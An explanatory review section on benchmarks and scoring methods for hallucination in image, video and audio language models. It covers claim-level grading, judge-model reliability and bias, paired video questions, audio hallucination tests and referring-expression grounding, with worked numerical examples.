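To measure how often a model adds something false to a free-form description, a grader has to compare the description with the image. CHAIR checks only which objects are mentioned, so it can't catch a wrong colour, a miscount or a misread clock. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people check about 104,000 model-written caption sentences. For many of the models, the most frequent errors were wrong attributes, such as colours and textures. About 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences contained an error, compared with 26.6% for ShareGPT, an older captioning model. Annotators could label a sentence "unknown" if, for instance, it mentioned a smell or an object too small to make out, and the scores exclude those sentences.

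### Splitting an answer into claims

A person or a judge model (a model that grades another model's output) can grade free-form answers. The grader usually splits an answer into separate claims, checks each one against the image and combines the results into one score. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions FaithScore, a 2024 method that breaks a response into "atomic facts" and verifies them one by one.

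Suppose a model describes the kitchen like this: "A red kettle stands on the counter beside a toaster. The gas hob has four burners, and the clock shows ten past four." A grader might find four claims, about the kettle, the toaster, the burners and the clock. Only the toaster claim is false, so the hallucination rate is 25%. A stricter grader would separate "there is a kettle", "it is red" and "it is on the counter", and split the rest the same way. That gives ten claims, and the two false ones are that there is a toaster and that it is beside the kettle.

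| Unit of scoring | False | Total | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Claim, coarse split | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Claim, fine split | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Word | 1 | 23 | 4% |

Weighting the claims also changes the hallucination rate. If the grader counts the toaster claim twice, because an invented object could mislead someone more than a wrong detail, the rate on the coarse split becomes 2/5, or 40%.

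A rate per claim also rewards padding. If the model adds four safe claims, such as that the room is a kitchen and the refrigerator is shut, the coarse rate falls from 25% to 12.5% even though the false claim about the toaster remains. The number of false claims per answer stays at one, so reporting both measures is useful.

Graders also need a rule for claims that depend on each other. If the model had written "a silver toaster", "silver" could count as a second error or as part of the first. *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with labels for individual words, would count it as part of the first. Its instructions are to mark the core of the error, here "toaster", and to mark other words only if they express a separate mistake.

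### From a single grade to counted claims

Early benchmarks graded each response as a whole. In MMHal-Bench (2023), a set of 96 questions about images, GPT-4 grades each response from 0 to 6 using the question and a human-written answer. A grade below 3 counts as a hallucination. On either side of that cut-off, more informative responses get higher grades, so the average grade mixes hallucination with informativeness. A model that gets a 6 on half of the questions and a 2 on the other half has an average of 4 and a hallucination rate of 50%, while a model that always gets a 3 has a lower average but a hallucination rate of 0%.

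Yan and colleagues used their framework, HQM, to measure the reliability and validity of benchmarks including MMHal-Bench. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was the judge for benchmarks that needed one. The table shows how closely the models' original scores correlated with their scores from a repeated run, from reworded questions and from human graders.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Repeated run | Reworded questions | Human judgement |
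|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes-or-no answers | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER (captions) | False objects | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | False objects, open vocabulary | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | Grade from a judge | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Grade from a judge | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HQH | Errors counted by a judge | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

MMHal-Bench was the least consistent between repeated runs, which Yan and colleagues attribute mainly to random variation in the judge's grades. OpenCHAIR's scores agreed least with human judgments. They say this is because it counts only invented objects, while captions also contain other kinds of error. That can't be the whole reason, because the AMBER caption test has the same limitation and its scores agreed with human judgments much better.

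Both caption tests were unreliable when the prompt's wording changed, because it changed the length of the captions. When "Describe the image." became "Provide a description of the image.", the average caption from one version of InstructBLIP shrank from 105 words to 10, and the model's share of false objects on AMBER fell from 15.1% to 3.7%.

Yan and colleagues built HQH, the last benchmark in the table, to replace the single grade with simpler decisions. It has 4,000 questions about existence, number, colour, action, spatial relations, comparisons, surroundings and text in the image. The judge first checks whether the main answer matches a reference answer, then counts any additional claims that contradict the image. The second step catches responses that answer correctly but add false details. GLM-4V-9B, an open model from 2024, got the main answer wrong in 32.1% of cases, but 42.2% of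 its responses contained at least one error.

The judge in HQH receives only text. Yan and colleagues chose this because earlier research had found that language models given detailed image descriptions could judge better than models given the image. But a text-only judge cannot check a claim about something its text leaves out.

### Finding the false words

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which parts are wrong. Wang and colleagues built DetailVerifyBench to test whether models can find the false words in long captions. It has 1,000 images, divided equally among software screenshots, nature photographs, charts, film frames and posters. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, wrote the captions, which average more than 200 words. Human annotators then corrected the errors and changed nothing else, so comparing the two versions shows where each error was. The annotators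 found 1,724 errors, with at least one in 90% of the poster captions but in only 26% of the nature captions.

The tested model has to copy the caption and put tags around the false words. The open model Qwen3.5-397B had the best F1, 0.13. It found 16% of the false words, and 15% of the words it marked were false. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.07.

Some of this difficulty comes from the scoring. If only "left" is wrong and the model marks "on the left of the door", it has found the error, but its precision is 1/6. Rare errors also make high precision hard to reach. Suppose four words in a 200-word caption are false. A model that finds two of them and wrongly marks only 2% of the others, about four words, has an F1 of 0.40. But neither problem explains why the best model missed most of the false words.

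Wang and colleagues also made a version with planted errors. Gemini 3 Flash changed facts in the corrected captions, and GPT-5.2 tried to spot the changes without seeing the image. The researchers removed the errors GPT-5.2 found and repeated the process. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an F1 of 0.66 on the remaining errors, more than five times its score on real errors.

Two rounds of filtering lowered GPT-5.2's F1, with access to the image, from 0.63 to 0.43. This drop is not surprising, since GPT-5.2 had chosen which errors to remove, but Qwen3-VL-8B's F1 also fell, from 0.57 to 0.39. Models can evidently find many planted errors from the text alone. The filtered and unfiltered versions ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.86, so planted errors may be good enough for comparing models, but they greatly overstate how well a model would find real errors.

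*GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) tests whether models can also explain an error and draw a box around the part of the image that shows it. The test set has 5,606 sentences about 2,569 images. Most of the sentences do not match their image because a captioning model or image generator made an error. GPT-5 grades the explanation, and the box counts as correct if its IoU with a human-drawn box reaches a threshold.

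| Model | Boxes correct at IoU 0.3 | At IoU 0.5 | At IoU 0.7 | Explanation (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.1% | 17.4% | 6.5% | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8% | 22.8% | 16.4% | 62 |
| Model trained on GAVEL | 42.6% | 30.2% | 18.4% | 58 |

Gao and colleagues trained the third model on about 35,000 more examples. This training nearly tripled the share of correct boxes at the lowest threshold, which had been 15.1%, but raised the explanation score by only four points.

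Annotators may disagree about the right box. For the invented toaster, one might mark the space beside the kettle and another the whole counter. So a low box score doesn't necessarily mean that the model's box is in the wrong place.

The explanation scores also depend on how readily a model reports errors. InternVL3.5-8B had the lowest average, 44, but it scored 82 on sentences that contained no error, compared with 58 for GPT-5. As with yes-or-no questions, a model that seldom reports errors will do well on sentences without them.

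### Judges with the same weaknesses

GPT-5 both took the GAVEL test and graded the explanations. A model that misreads an image when answering may misread it the same way when grading, and so accept its own mistake.

HalluWord has a similar problem with its labels. It has 9,000 answers, averaging about ten words, that six open models gave to the same 1,500 questions. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, and Claude 5.0 Opus independently marked the false words, and Shi and colleagues kept the labels for the 83% of answers on which the two models agreed exactly. People settled most of the remaining cases. When GPT-6.1-sol was tested against these labels, it found the false words with an F1 between 63% and 79%, depending on which model had written the answer. Its score therefore partly measures agreement with its own earlier decisions, though it had a reference answer when it made the labels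 and none when it took the test.

HalDec-Bench avoids this problem because its labels come from people. Saito and colleagues asked each judge to score how well a sentence matched the image, then calculated how often a correct sentence scored higher than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge and averaged 79.8% over captions from eight models, but only 54.2% on its own.

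Every judge did poorly on Gemini's captions, with a best result of 62.2%, so Gemini's own low score on them doesn't prove that it is especially bad at spotting its own errors. The comparison with GPT-5 is better evidence. Gemini did as well as GPT-5 or better on captions from each of the other seven models, including GPT-5 itself, but scored six points lower than GPT-5 on Gemini's captions. Gemini's mistakes are hard for any judge to find, and they seem to be somewhat harder for Gemini.

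### How well judges agree with people

Researchers often test judges by showing them a question, an image and two answers and asking which answer is better. A judge's accuracy is the share of answer pairs on which it agrees with people, so guessing gives 50%.

Seeing the image sometimes makes little difference to how accurately a model judges answers. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested six models with and without the image on VL-RewardBench, a set of difficult answer pairs. The image raised accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, went from 57.9% to 61.1%. On a second benchmark, the gains were under three points, and two models did slightly worse with the image.

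Zou and colleagues trace this to a preference for informative answers. In one of their examples, the question is about the name of a park, and the photograph does not show the name. The judge was given two answers, one stating that the name isn't visible and one with an invented name that was supposedly written on a bench. It chose the invented name, even though the same model answered that the name could not be determined when it was asked directly.

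On the second benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of those where they preferred the less informative one. A judge that simply had trouble reading the image would score near 50% on those pairs, so 26.3% suggests that GPT-4o favors detail. This is a serious flaw in a judge of hallucination, because unsupported details also make an answer look more informative. When Zou and colleagues had the judge first correct both answers against the image and then compare them with the corrected text, GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. It still disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs where they preferred the less informative answer.

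A judge may be using the image even if seeing it improves its verdicts only slightly, because the wording of the two answers may already show which is better. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) audited nine judges with edited images and found that most did use the image.

Model judges have improved, but they still fall short of people. The best models agreed with people on 72% of pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025). On the 4,000 harder pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 3 Pro reached 75 to 80% and people more than 90%. *RubricRM* (2026) reports similar model results on the image-editing part of that set, with 74.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.4% for a much smaller model trained specifically as a judge.

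Hu and colleagues selected the pairs in a way that makes the gap between models and people look larger. For three of the four tasks, they removed pairs on which nine judge models almost all agreed, which lowers the models' scores, and then removed pairs on which the human annotators disagreed too much, which raises the human score. Those three tasks also concern generated images, so they provide little evidence about hallucinated answers. In the fourth task, judges compare answers to questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.5% on it, GPT-5 scored 70.2%, and GPT-4o scored 51.9%, barely better than guessing.

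Asking a judge repeatedly hardly helps. When Hu and colleagues took the majority vote of nine judgements, the largest improvement was 1.2 points. Most of the errors are therefore systematic, so averaging does not remove them.

Judge models sometimes agree closely with people. GPT-4o's scores in HQH had a correlation of 0.96 with human judgement, although the same model did little better than guess on Hu and colleagues' reasoning pairs. The HQH task takes much less visual skill because the judge compares an answer with a reference instead of checking it against an image. A reference also helps judges that do see the image. For a judge that Shi and colleagues trained, a reference raised the F1 from 64.5% to 70.2% on answers from a model whose labels were not used in training.

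The correlation of 0.96 comes from older open models, whose errors are easier to find. In HalDec-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro scored more than 85% on captions from four older models but 75.8% on GPT-5's. Correlation is also a lenient standard, so the hallucination rates themselves may still be wrong.

Suppose that a judge catches 60% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If 10% of a model's claims are false, the judge reports 0.6 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%, or 10.5%. If the developers then halve the true rate to 5%, the judge reports 7.75%, so the improvement looks like a quarter instead of a half. Researchers can correct for this if people grade a sample of the same answers:

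true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the first model this gives (10.5 − 5) ÷ (60 − 5), or 10%. The sample has to come from the model under test, because a judge that catches 60% of another model's errors may catch far fewer of the errors it makes itself.

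## Tests for video and sound

A model can make more kinds of error about a video or a recording than about a photograph. Suppose a short film of the kitchen shows someone filling the red kettle, lighting a burner and then pouring tea. A model may invent an object, such as the toaster, but it may also invent an event (the person washes a cup), reverse the order of two real events, misjudge which lasted longer, or supply a cause that the film doesn't show, such as a guest arriving. Benchmarks differ in which of these errors they count. *NOAH* (2025) defines an event as the participants and what they do, so it doesn't count "fills a blue kettle" as an event hallucination, although the colour is wrong.

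The model may also never have received the evidence. Most systems give it only a limited number of frames, often evenly spaced. *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) used 227 long videos in which people had marked the stretch that answers each question. The median video lasted 26 minutes and the median stretch 10 seconds, or 0.64% of the video. If a system takes 32 evenly spaced frames from a 26-minute video, they are 49 seconds apart, so a given 10-second stretch has about a 21% chance of containing one. If it contains none, the model has to guess or abstain.

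Sound is hard to label completely. Sources overlap, and a listener who describes a street recording may not mention a dog barking faintly behind the traffic. If a model reports the dog, a test based on that description will count a true statement as a hallucination. Missing COCO labels cause similar errors in tests on photographs.

### Paired questions about video

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *VideoHallucer*, adapted yes-or-no questions to video. They wrote the questions in pairs. The basic question is about something the video shows, and the "hallucinated" question is about something it doesn't show. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly:

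score = pairs with both answers right ÷ all pairs

A model that answers yes to every question gets half of them right but scores 0%, and one that answers at random scores about 25%.

The 948 videos average 85.6 seconds, and the questions fall into five groups. Three groups concern contradictions of the video in objects and their relations, in time, and in details such as counts or on-screen text. The time questions cover whether an event comes at the beginning or the end, which of two events comes first, and which lasts longer, but not what causes an event. The other two groups concern claims the video cannot confirm, with one group for claims that are true in general ("factual") and one for claims that are false ("non-factual").

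*VideoHallucer* bases many of its factual questions on instructional videos with the last steps cut. In one example, the video shows part of a recipe for beef tacos. The basic question is whether, based on the video, one should drain the fat and move the meat to a bowl. The second question is whether one should fill the shells and add sour cream, cheese and lettuce. The expected answer to the second is no, because the edited video lacks that step. But anyone making tacos should fill the shells, so the item partly tests how strictly a model interprets "based on the video". None of the 11 models with published results on the factual questions scored above 16.5%.

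The table combines results from 2024 with later ones from Gong and colleagues. EVA is an open system that chooses which parts of a video to examine before it answers.

| Model | Year of test | Basic | Hallucinated | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChatGPT | 2024 | 92.8% | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 83.6% | 42.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 75.1% | 74.2% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2026 | 74.6% | 68.8% | 49.6% |
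| EVA | 2026 | 88.3% | 45.8% | 39.1% |
| People | 2024 | 90.0% | 88.8% | 85.0% |

EVA scored highest on basic questions and lowest on pairs among the five open systems that Gong and colleagues tested. It answers yes too readily, as many models do on POPE. None of the five matched GPT-4o's score from two years earlier, but all five are small, so this is weak evidence about the best current models.

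Some pairs don't require the video. In *ARGUS*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a subset of the questions without the video, and it got 32.5% of the pairs right. It got 61.3% on non-factual questions about instructional videos, presumably because it could recognise a nonsensical cooking step from the text.

Other video tests don't require more than one frame. Wang and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5, which handles only images, the middle frame of each video. It scored 61.5% on objects and relations, better than Gemini 1.5 Pro with video (52%) and close to GPT-4o (66%). The questions about time better test what video adds to still images. The best of the 11 models scored 28% on them, hardly above guessing.

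Other benchmarks use unusual events to test whether a model's answers reflect what usually happens rather than what the video shows. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) describes one of these, EventHallusion, as having 109 videos of rare events, 193 that mix rare and common events, and 95 with questions that suggest an event the video doesn't contain.

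### Invented and omitted content in descriptions

A model that answers a question correctly may still get the same fact wrong in a description. In an example from Rawal and colleagues, LLaVA-OV-7B, an open model from 2024, confirmed that a clip showed one chameleon but described two in its caption. ARGUS therefore scores free-form descriptions of 500 videos, which average 26 seconds, against human captions that average 477 words.

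A judge model, GPT-4o, sorts each sentence of the model's caption into summary, visual description or action. It then decides whether the human caption supports the sentence, and if so, which line supports it. An unsupported sentence costs 1. Supported actions cost nothing if they are in the right order, and each pair of actions in the wrong order costs 0.1. The program looks for the matching with the lowest total cost, so one badly misplaced action may count as a single unsupported sentence instead of a long series of order errors. In the ordinary case the score is:

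hallucination cost = (unsupported sentences + 0.1 × reversed pairs) ÷ (n − d + 0.1 × d(d − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of sentences in the caption and d is the number of supported actions. The denominator is the highest possible cost for that caption.

Suppose a model describes the tea film in five sentences: the person pours tea, fills the kettle and lights a burner, the kettle is red, and there is a toaster beside it. The toaster adds 1 to the penalty. The model also puts the pouring before two actions it should follow, which adds 0.2. The maximum penalty is 5 − 3 + 0.3, or 2.3, so the hallucination cost is 1.2 ÷ 2.3, or 52%.

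The omission cost uses the same formula with the captions swapped. If the human caption has six sentences, covering the three actions, the kettle, the knife block and the clock, the model has omitted two of them, and its omission cost is (2 + 0.2) ÷ (6 − 3 + 0.3), or 67%.

If the model had put the actions in the right order, its hallucination cost would still be 43%, although only one sentence in five is false, because the denominator leaves out most of the credit for supported actions. Adding two more true sentences about the kitchen's appearance would lower the cost from 52% to 28% without removing any error. So a cost of 41%, the lowest in the 2025 tests, does not mean that 41% of the sentences were false.

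A true detail also counts as a hallucination if the human caption leaves it out. The captions are long, which limits this problem, and people who watched the videos agreed with 91% of the judge's verdicts. Scores changed little when Rawal and colleagues reworded the request for a description, unlike scores on the image-caption tests that Yan and colleagues examined. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, averaged 62.1 with one wording and 62.9 across several.

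Of the 23 models in the 2025 tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, with an omission cost of about 60%. GPT-4o's hallucination cost was 44%. A version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video came close at 45%, but its omission cost was 85%, so it seems to have kept its hallucinations down partly by leaving things out. Across all the models, however, the two costs had a correlation of 0.65, so models that invented less also tended to omit less. Among the open models that Gong and colleagues tested in 2026, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best, with a hallucination cost of 51% and an omission cost of 82%.

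Using more video frames reduced omissions in every model that Rawal and colleagues checked, but it didn't always reduce hallucinations. As the number of frames rose from 2 to 64, Gemini 2.0 Flash's hallucination cost fell by about 10%, while Qwen2.5-VL's fell at first and then rose again. Missing evidence is therefore only one cause of false statements about video.

A model can also appear to hallucinate less after losing most of its visual input. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) reports ARGUS scores for methods that discard 90% of a model's visual tokens to save computation. One of them, FastVid, lowered the hallucination cost from 55.1 to 51.5 but raised the omission cost from 73.3 to 79.0.

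### Details from the wrong event

In a long video, a model may recognise everything correctly and still attach a detail to the wrong event. *ELV-Halluc*, a benchmark by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), measures this error, which they call semantic aggregation hallucination.

Suppose a woman peels carrots early in a cookery video and a man slices lemons later on. A false caption can borrow a detail from elsewhere in the video ("the woman peels lemons") or bring in one that appears nowhere ("the woman peels potatoes"). A model that rejects the potatoes but accepts the lemons has noticed what the video contains but mixed up the events. As in VideoHallucer, each false caption comes with a true one, and the model must judge both correctly. Two scores compare the results:

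difference = accuracy with absent details − accuracy with borrowed details

ratio = difference ÷ (1 − accuracy with borrowed details)

If a model gets 55% of the pairs with absent details right and 40% of those with borrowed details, the difference is 15 points. Dividing this by the 60% of borrowed-detail pairs it gets wrong gives a ratio of 25%, which estimates how much of its failure on those pairs comes from mixing up events.

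Neither score means much if overall accuracy is very low. Gong and colleagues found a seemingly excellent difference of −0.5 points for EVA, but it got only 0.6% of the pairs right, which left almost no room for a difference. Qwen2-VL-7B had a difference of 5.8 points and an accuracy of 8.1%, which implies about 11% accuracy with absent details and 5% with borrowed ones. All five systems scored below the 25% expected from guessing, probably more because they accept any plausible caption than because they confuse events. That explanation fits Video-R1 less well. This open reasoning model had a difference of −0.3 points but got 15.2% of the pairs right.

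### Yes-or-no questions about sound

Early tests of hallucination about sound were modelled on POPE. In *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions*, Kuan, Huang and Lee (2024) had models caption recordings and answer whether a particular sound, such as a dog barking, occurred in them. The models captioned recordings about as well as specialised systems did, but answered the questions poorly. A wrong "yes" therefore did not always mean that the model had failed to recognise the sounds in the recording.

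*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) describes two later benchmarks that cover more kinds of error. AHa-Bench (2025) has 906 items on 396 recordings and covers errors about what people say, how things sound, and the two together. Most of its questions are yes-or-no, and GPT-4o sorts the responses into "yes", "no" and "unknown" for comparison with the answer key. HalluAudio (2026) has 5,720 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and a program extracts the answers using keywords and other rules.

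Both benchmarks count wrong answers, which are not the same as unsupported statements. Suppose a model is asked whether a recording contains a violin, and it does. A model that replies "I can't tell" gets no credit, although it has invented nothing. If it replies "Yes, a violin, played by a woman in a church", it gets full credit, although a recording cannot show who was playing.

Soi and colleagues took 1,000 responses from each benchmark, drawn about equally from eight open models. They scored each set with the benchmark's own method, with human annotators, and with a judge model that checks for unsupported claims. On both, the benchmark's own method gave a much higher hallucination rate than the annotators did, while the judge model's rate was close to the annotators'. The benchmarks' methods had counted admissions of uncertainty, corrections of a misleading question, and incomplete but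 supported answers as hallucinations.

### What MISHAP-Bench measures

Soi and colleagues' own benchmark has 12,000 open-ended questions about 3,000 recordings, split equally among music, speech and other sounds. Half of the questions concern the recording itself. They may contradict it, ask about something absent from it, or deny something in it. One asks how many times a cat meows in a recording that contains only a doorbell. The other half call for outside knowledge. Some ask for obscure facts or details that nobody could know from the sound, such as which microphone someone used. Others cite an invented reference work or assume something false, such as that Alberta is a US state.

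The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, works only from text. It reads the question, the response, a written description of the recording and a set of criteria for that question, and it can search the web when the question requires outside knowledge. Its verdicts matched human ones on 90.1% of a sample of 1,000 responses, compared with about 94% agreement between people. But the researchers had revised the criteria and the judge's instructions based on disagreements in that same sample, so agreement on new responses may be lower. Like the text-only judge in HQH, it can't confirm anything that its text leaves out.

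The table shows how often ten models hallucinated on questions about the recording and on knowledge questions. The last four columns give the overall rate with four methods intended to reduce hallucination. Soi and colleagues could not apply these methods to two models because they lacked access to the models' internal scores.

| Model | Recording | Knowledge | Overall | AAD | VCD | MTI | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
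| Qwen2.5-Omni | 48.2% | 23.9% | 36.1% | 35.9% | 38.3% | 35.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 48.6% | 24.4% | 36.5% | – | – | – | – |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 55.5% | 39.5% | 47.5% | – | – | – | – |
| Kimi-Audio | 57.7% | 43.3% | 50.5% | 32.8% | 49.3% | 51.3% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 57.9% | 49.4% | 53.6% | 49.0% | 48.3% | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| Covo-Audio | 73.1% | 49.5% | 61.3% | 43.6% | 61.9% | 68.3% | 60.1% |
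| Qwen3-Omni | 68.2% | 59.0% | 63.6% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 63.6% | 62.4% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 65.2% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 48.9% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 73.1% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 68.5% | 67.4% | 74.2% | 66.7% |
| MiMo-Audio | 78.5% | 71.1% | 74.8% | 56.0% | 74.5% | 75.3% | 76.7% |

These rates apply to questions designed to mislead, so they do not show how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. The overall rate also combines false claims about the recording with false claims about other things, such as Alberta. For knowledge questions, the judge is instructed not to count mishearing the recording. The first column is therefore closer to hallucination as defined here. By that measure, Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, still accepted or invented something false about nearly half of the recordings it was asked about.

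All ten models hallucinated most about music and least about speech. Soi and colleagues suggest that words give a model something explicit to check a question against, whereas the model has to interpret the sound itself when a misleading question is about instruments or background noise.

Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from 2025, and the much newer Gemini had almost the same overall hallucination rate, but their rates differed widely on some types of question. On questions about unknowable details, Qwen hallucinated 1.4% of the time and Gemini 34.2%. On questions with a false assumption about the world, Qwen's rate was 54.6% and Gemini's 25.8%. Qwen declined to answer about three quarters of the knowledge questions on speech and other sounds. Declining is often right on this benchmark, but the score doesn't penalise a model for declining questions it should answer.

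### Subtracting what the model expects

The four methods in the table all adjust the scores from which a model picks its next token. Audio-aware decoding (AAD), the only one developed for sound, runs the model with and without the recording and combines the results:

new score = 2 × score with the recording − score without it

Suppose that "bark" scores 3.0 with the recording and 2.8 without it, while "doorbell" scores 2.9 with it and 1.0 without it. The model would normally choose "bark". The new scores are 3.2 for "bark" and 4.8 for "doorbell", so the model now chooses "doorbell", the word whose score the recording raised more.

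VCD, which also appeared in the tests on image captions, uses a noisy copy of the recording instead of removing the recording. MTI compares the model's normal scores with those it gives after an instruction to ignore the audio, but only when the model is uncertain. DoLa compares the model's final layer with an earlier one, without changing the recording.

AAD lowered the overall rate for all eight models, from an average of 59.5% to 48.6%. None of the other three methods changed the average by more than two points. But AAD's reduction was almost 18 points for Kimi-Audio and only 0.2 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Qwen's rate fell from 37.2% to 25.2% on questions about the content of speech, but rose from 50.6% to 64.4% on the equivalent questions about other sounds. The hallucination rate alone does not show how much of the overall improvement came from better use of the recording and how much from declining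 to answer.

### When picture and sound disagree

A model that receives both video and sound can infer the content of one from the other. It may report barking because a dog is visible, even if the dog is silent, or report a car in view because an engine is audible off screen. Both inferences are often right in everyday footage, so tests need videos in which they are wrong.

*AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) has 6,408 items based on 2,136 videos. Some questions ask whether a visible object is making a sound, and others whether the source of a sound is visible. The benchmark also tests whether a model can tell when the picture and sound don't match, and whether it can describe both correctly. Most audio-visual models of the time often misjudged the sound because of the picture, or the picture because of the sound. Fine-tuning made one of them less prone to these errors, so the problem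 was at least partly due to training.

*The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) attributes such errors to models relying too much on one channel or having learned that certain sights and sounds usually go together. The benchmark scores each model on the share of present objects and events it confirms (the hit rate) and the share of absent ones it rejects (one minus the false-alarm rate). As on POPE, a model that readily answers yes will tend to do well on the first score and badly on the second.

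A wrong answer on such a test does not prove that the other channel caused it. If a model says that a silent dog is barking, the picture may have misled it, or it may have mistaken some other noise for a bark. Repeating the question with the sound alone would help to tell these two causes apart. If the model then correctly says that nothing is barking, the picture probably caused the error.

### Failing to receive, perceive or report

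Suppose a model says that the person in the tea film turned off the burner, although the film shows it still burning at the end. The model may have received no frame of the burner after the tea was poured. It may have received one but failed to detect the flame. Or it may have detected the flame and still given the more typical answer, since people usually turn burners off. VideoHallucer, ARGUS and ELV-Halluc would record the same error in each case.

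Researchers can settle the first possibility by checking which frames the model received. They can also supply the right stretch of video directly, as Gong and colleagues did. But scores often come from models that received different amounts of input. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept each model's usual number of frames.

The other two possibilities are harder to separate. Wang and colleagues tried a method in which the model extracts information from the video, answers, explains its answer and then answers again. On questions about time, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 18.5% to 44% of pairs. The video was the same, so at least some of the earlier errors probably weren't due to missing evidence. The same method lowered the score of PLLaVA, an open model, from 23.5% to 7%.

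Evidence from inside the models is also inconclusive about whether a model that answers wrongly had first detected the right answer. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which a model gave a wrong answer about an image. In 43% of them, a layer chosen by its attention pattern favoured the correct answer before later layers overrode it. But the questions were yes-or-no, so a layer with no information about the image could also favour the correct answer about half the time.

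In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) estimated how much each input token contributed to an answer. They found that hallucinations often occurred when the image or sound contributed less, and that changing this contribution changed the answers. A low contribution could mean that the model failed to use clear evidence, or that the encoder gave it little useful information.

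## Tests that ask the model to mark an object with a box or a mask

When a model says that the kettle is blue, the answer doesn't show which part of the photograph it connected with the word "kettle". Researchers can check this more directly by having the model mark the object. They give it a photograph and a referring expression, a phrase that picks out one object, such as "the red cup on the left". In referring expression comprehension, the model returns a box around the object, and in referring expression segmentation, it returns a mask.

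Most current models write a box as text coordinates. According to Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, some use ordinary digits, while others round each position to a fixed grid and have a special token for each grid value. A mask has too many pixels to write out this way. Systems such as LISA, a 2024 model, therefore connect the language model to a separate segmentation component that draws the mask.

### RefCOCO and ReasonSeg

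The standard tests are RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, which date from 2014 to 2016 and use expressions that refer to objects in COCO photographs. The expressions average 3.6 words in the first two sets and 8.4 in RefCOCOg. The score is the share of expressions for which the model's box has an IoU above 0.5 with the correct box. This threshold is lenient, since a box that contains the whole correct box and has almost twice its area will pass.

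Reasoning segmentation uses less direct queries. In ReasonSeg, the dataset introduced with LISA, a query might be "item used for watering plants", and the model has to infer which object this describes before it draws a mask. Researchers score masks by the average IoU over all images or by cumulative IoU, which divides the total area of overlap by the total area of union.

Cumulative IoU gives large objects more weight. Suppose a model masks 90,000 pixels of a 100,000-pixel bus and nothing outside it, but completely misses a 1,000-pixel cup and masks 1,000 pixels of the table instead. The average IoU is (0.9 + 0) ÷ 2, or 0.45. The cumulative IoU is 90,000 ÷ 102,000, or 0.88, although the model missed one of the two objects.

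### How much of the expression a model needs

Models now commonly score above 90% on RefCOCO, but Dong, Yang and colleagues found in *Ref-Adv* (2026) that a model can get many of the answers right without understanding the whole expression. They built a harder test from photographs with at least three objects of the same category. For most of the expressions, GPT-4o picked out the two most similar objects, listed what set them apart from the rest and from each other, and wrote an expression with only enough detail to identify one of them. Some expressions rule out the look-alike, for instance by saying that the target is not silver.

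People wrote the remaining expressions. Three annotators checked every expression, and Dong and colleagues kept it only if all three agreed that it was correct and unambiguous and that the photograph contained a close look-alike. More than 80% of GPT-4o's expressions failed this check. The final set covers 5,000 objects, and its expressions average 11.5 words.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from early 2025, with the original expressions and with three kinds of damaged ones.

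| Expression | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| One descriptor deleted | 88.0% | 83.6% | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| Words in random order | 82.8% | 78.2% | 75.3% | 41.5% |
| "the one" | 35.1% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 21.4% |

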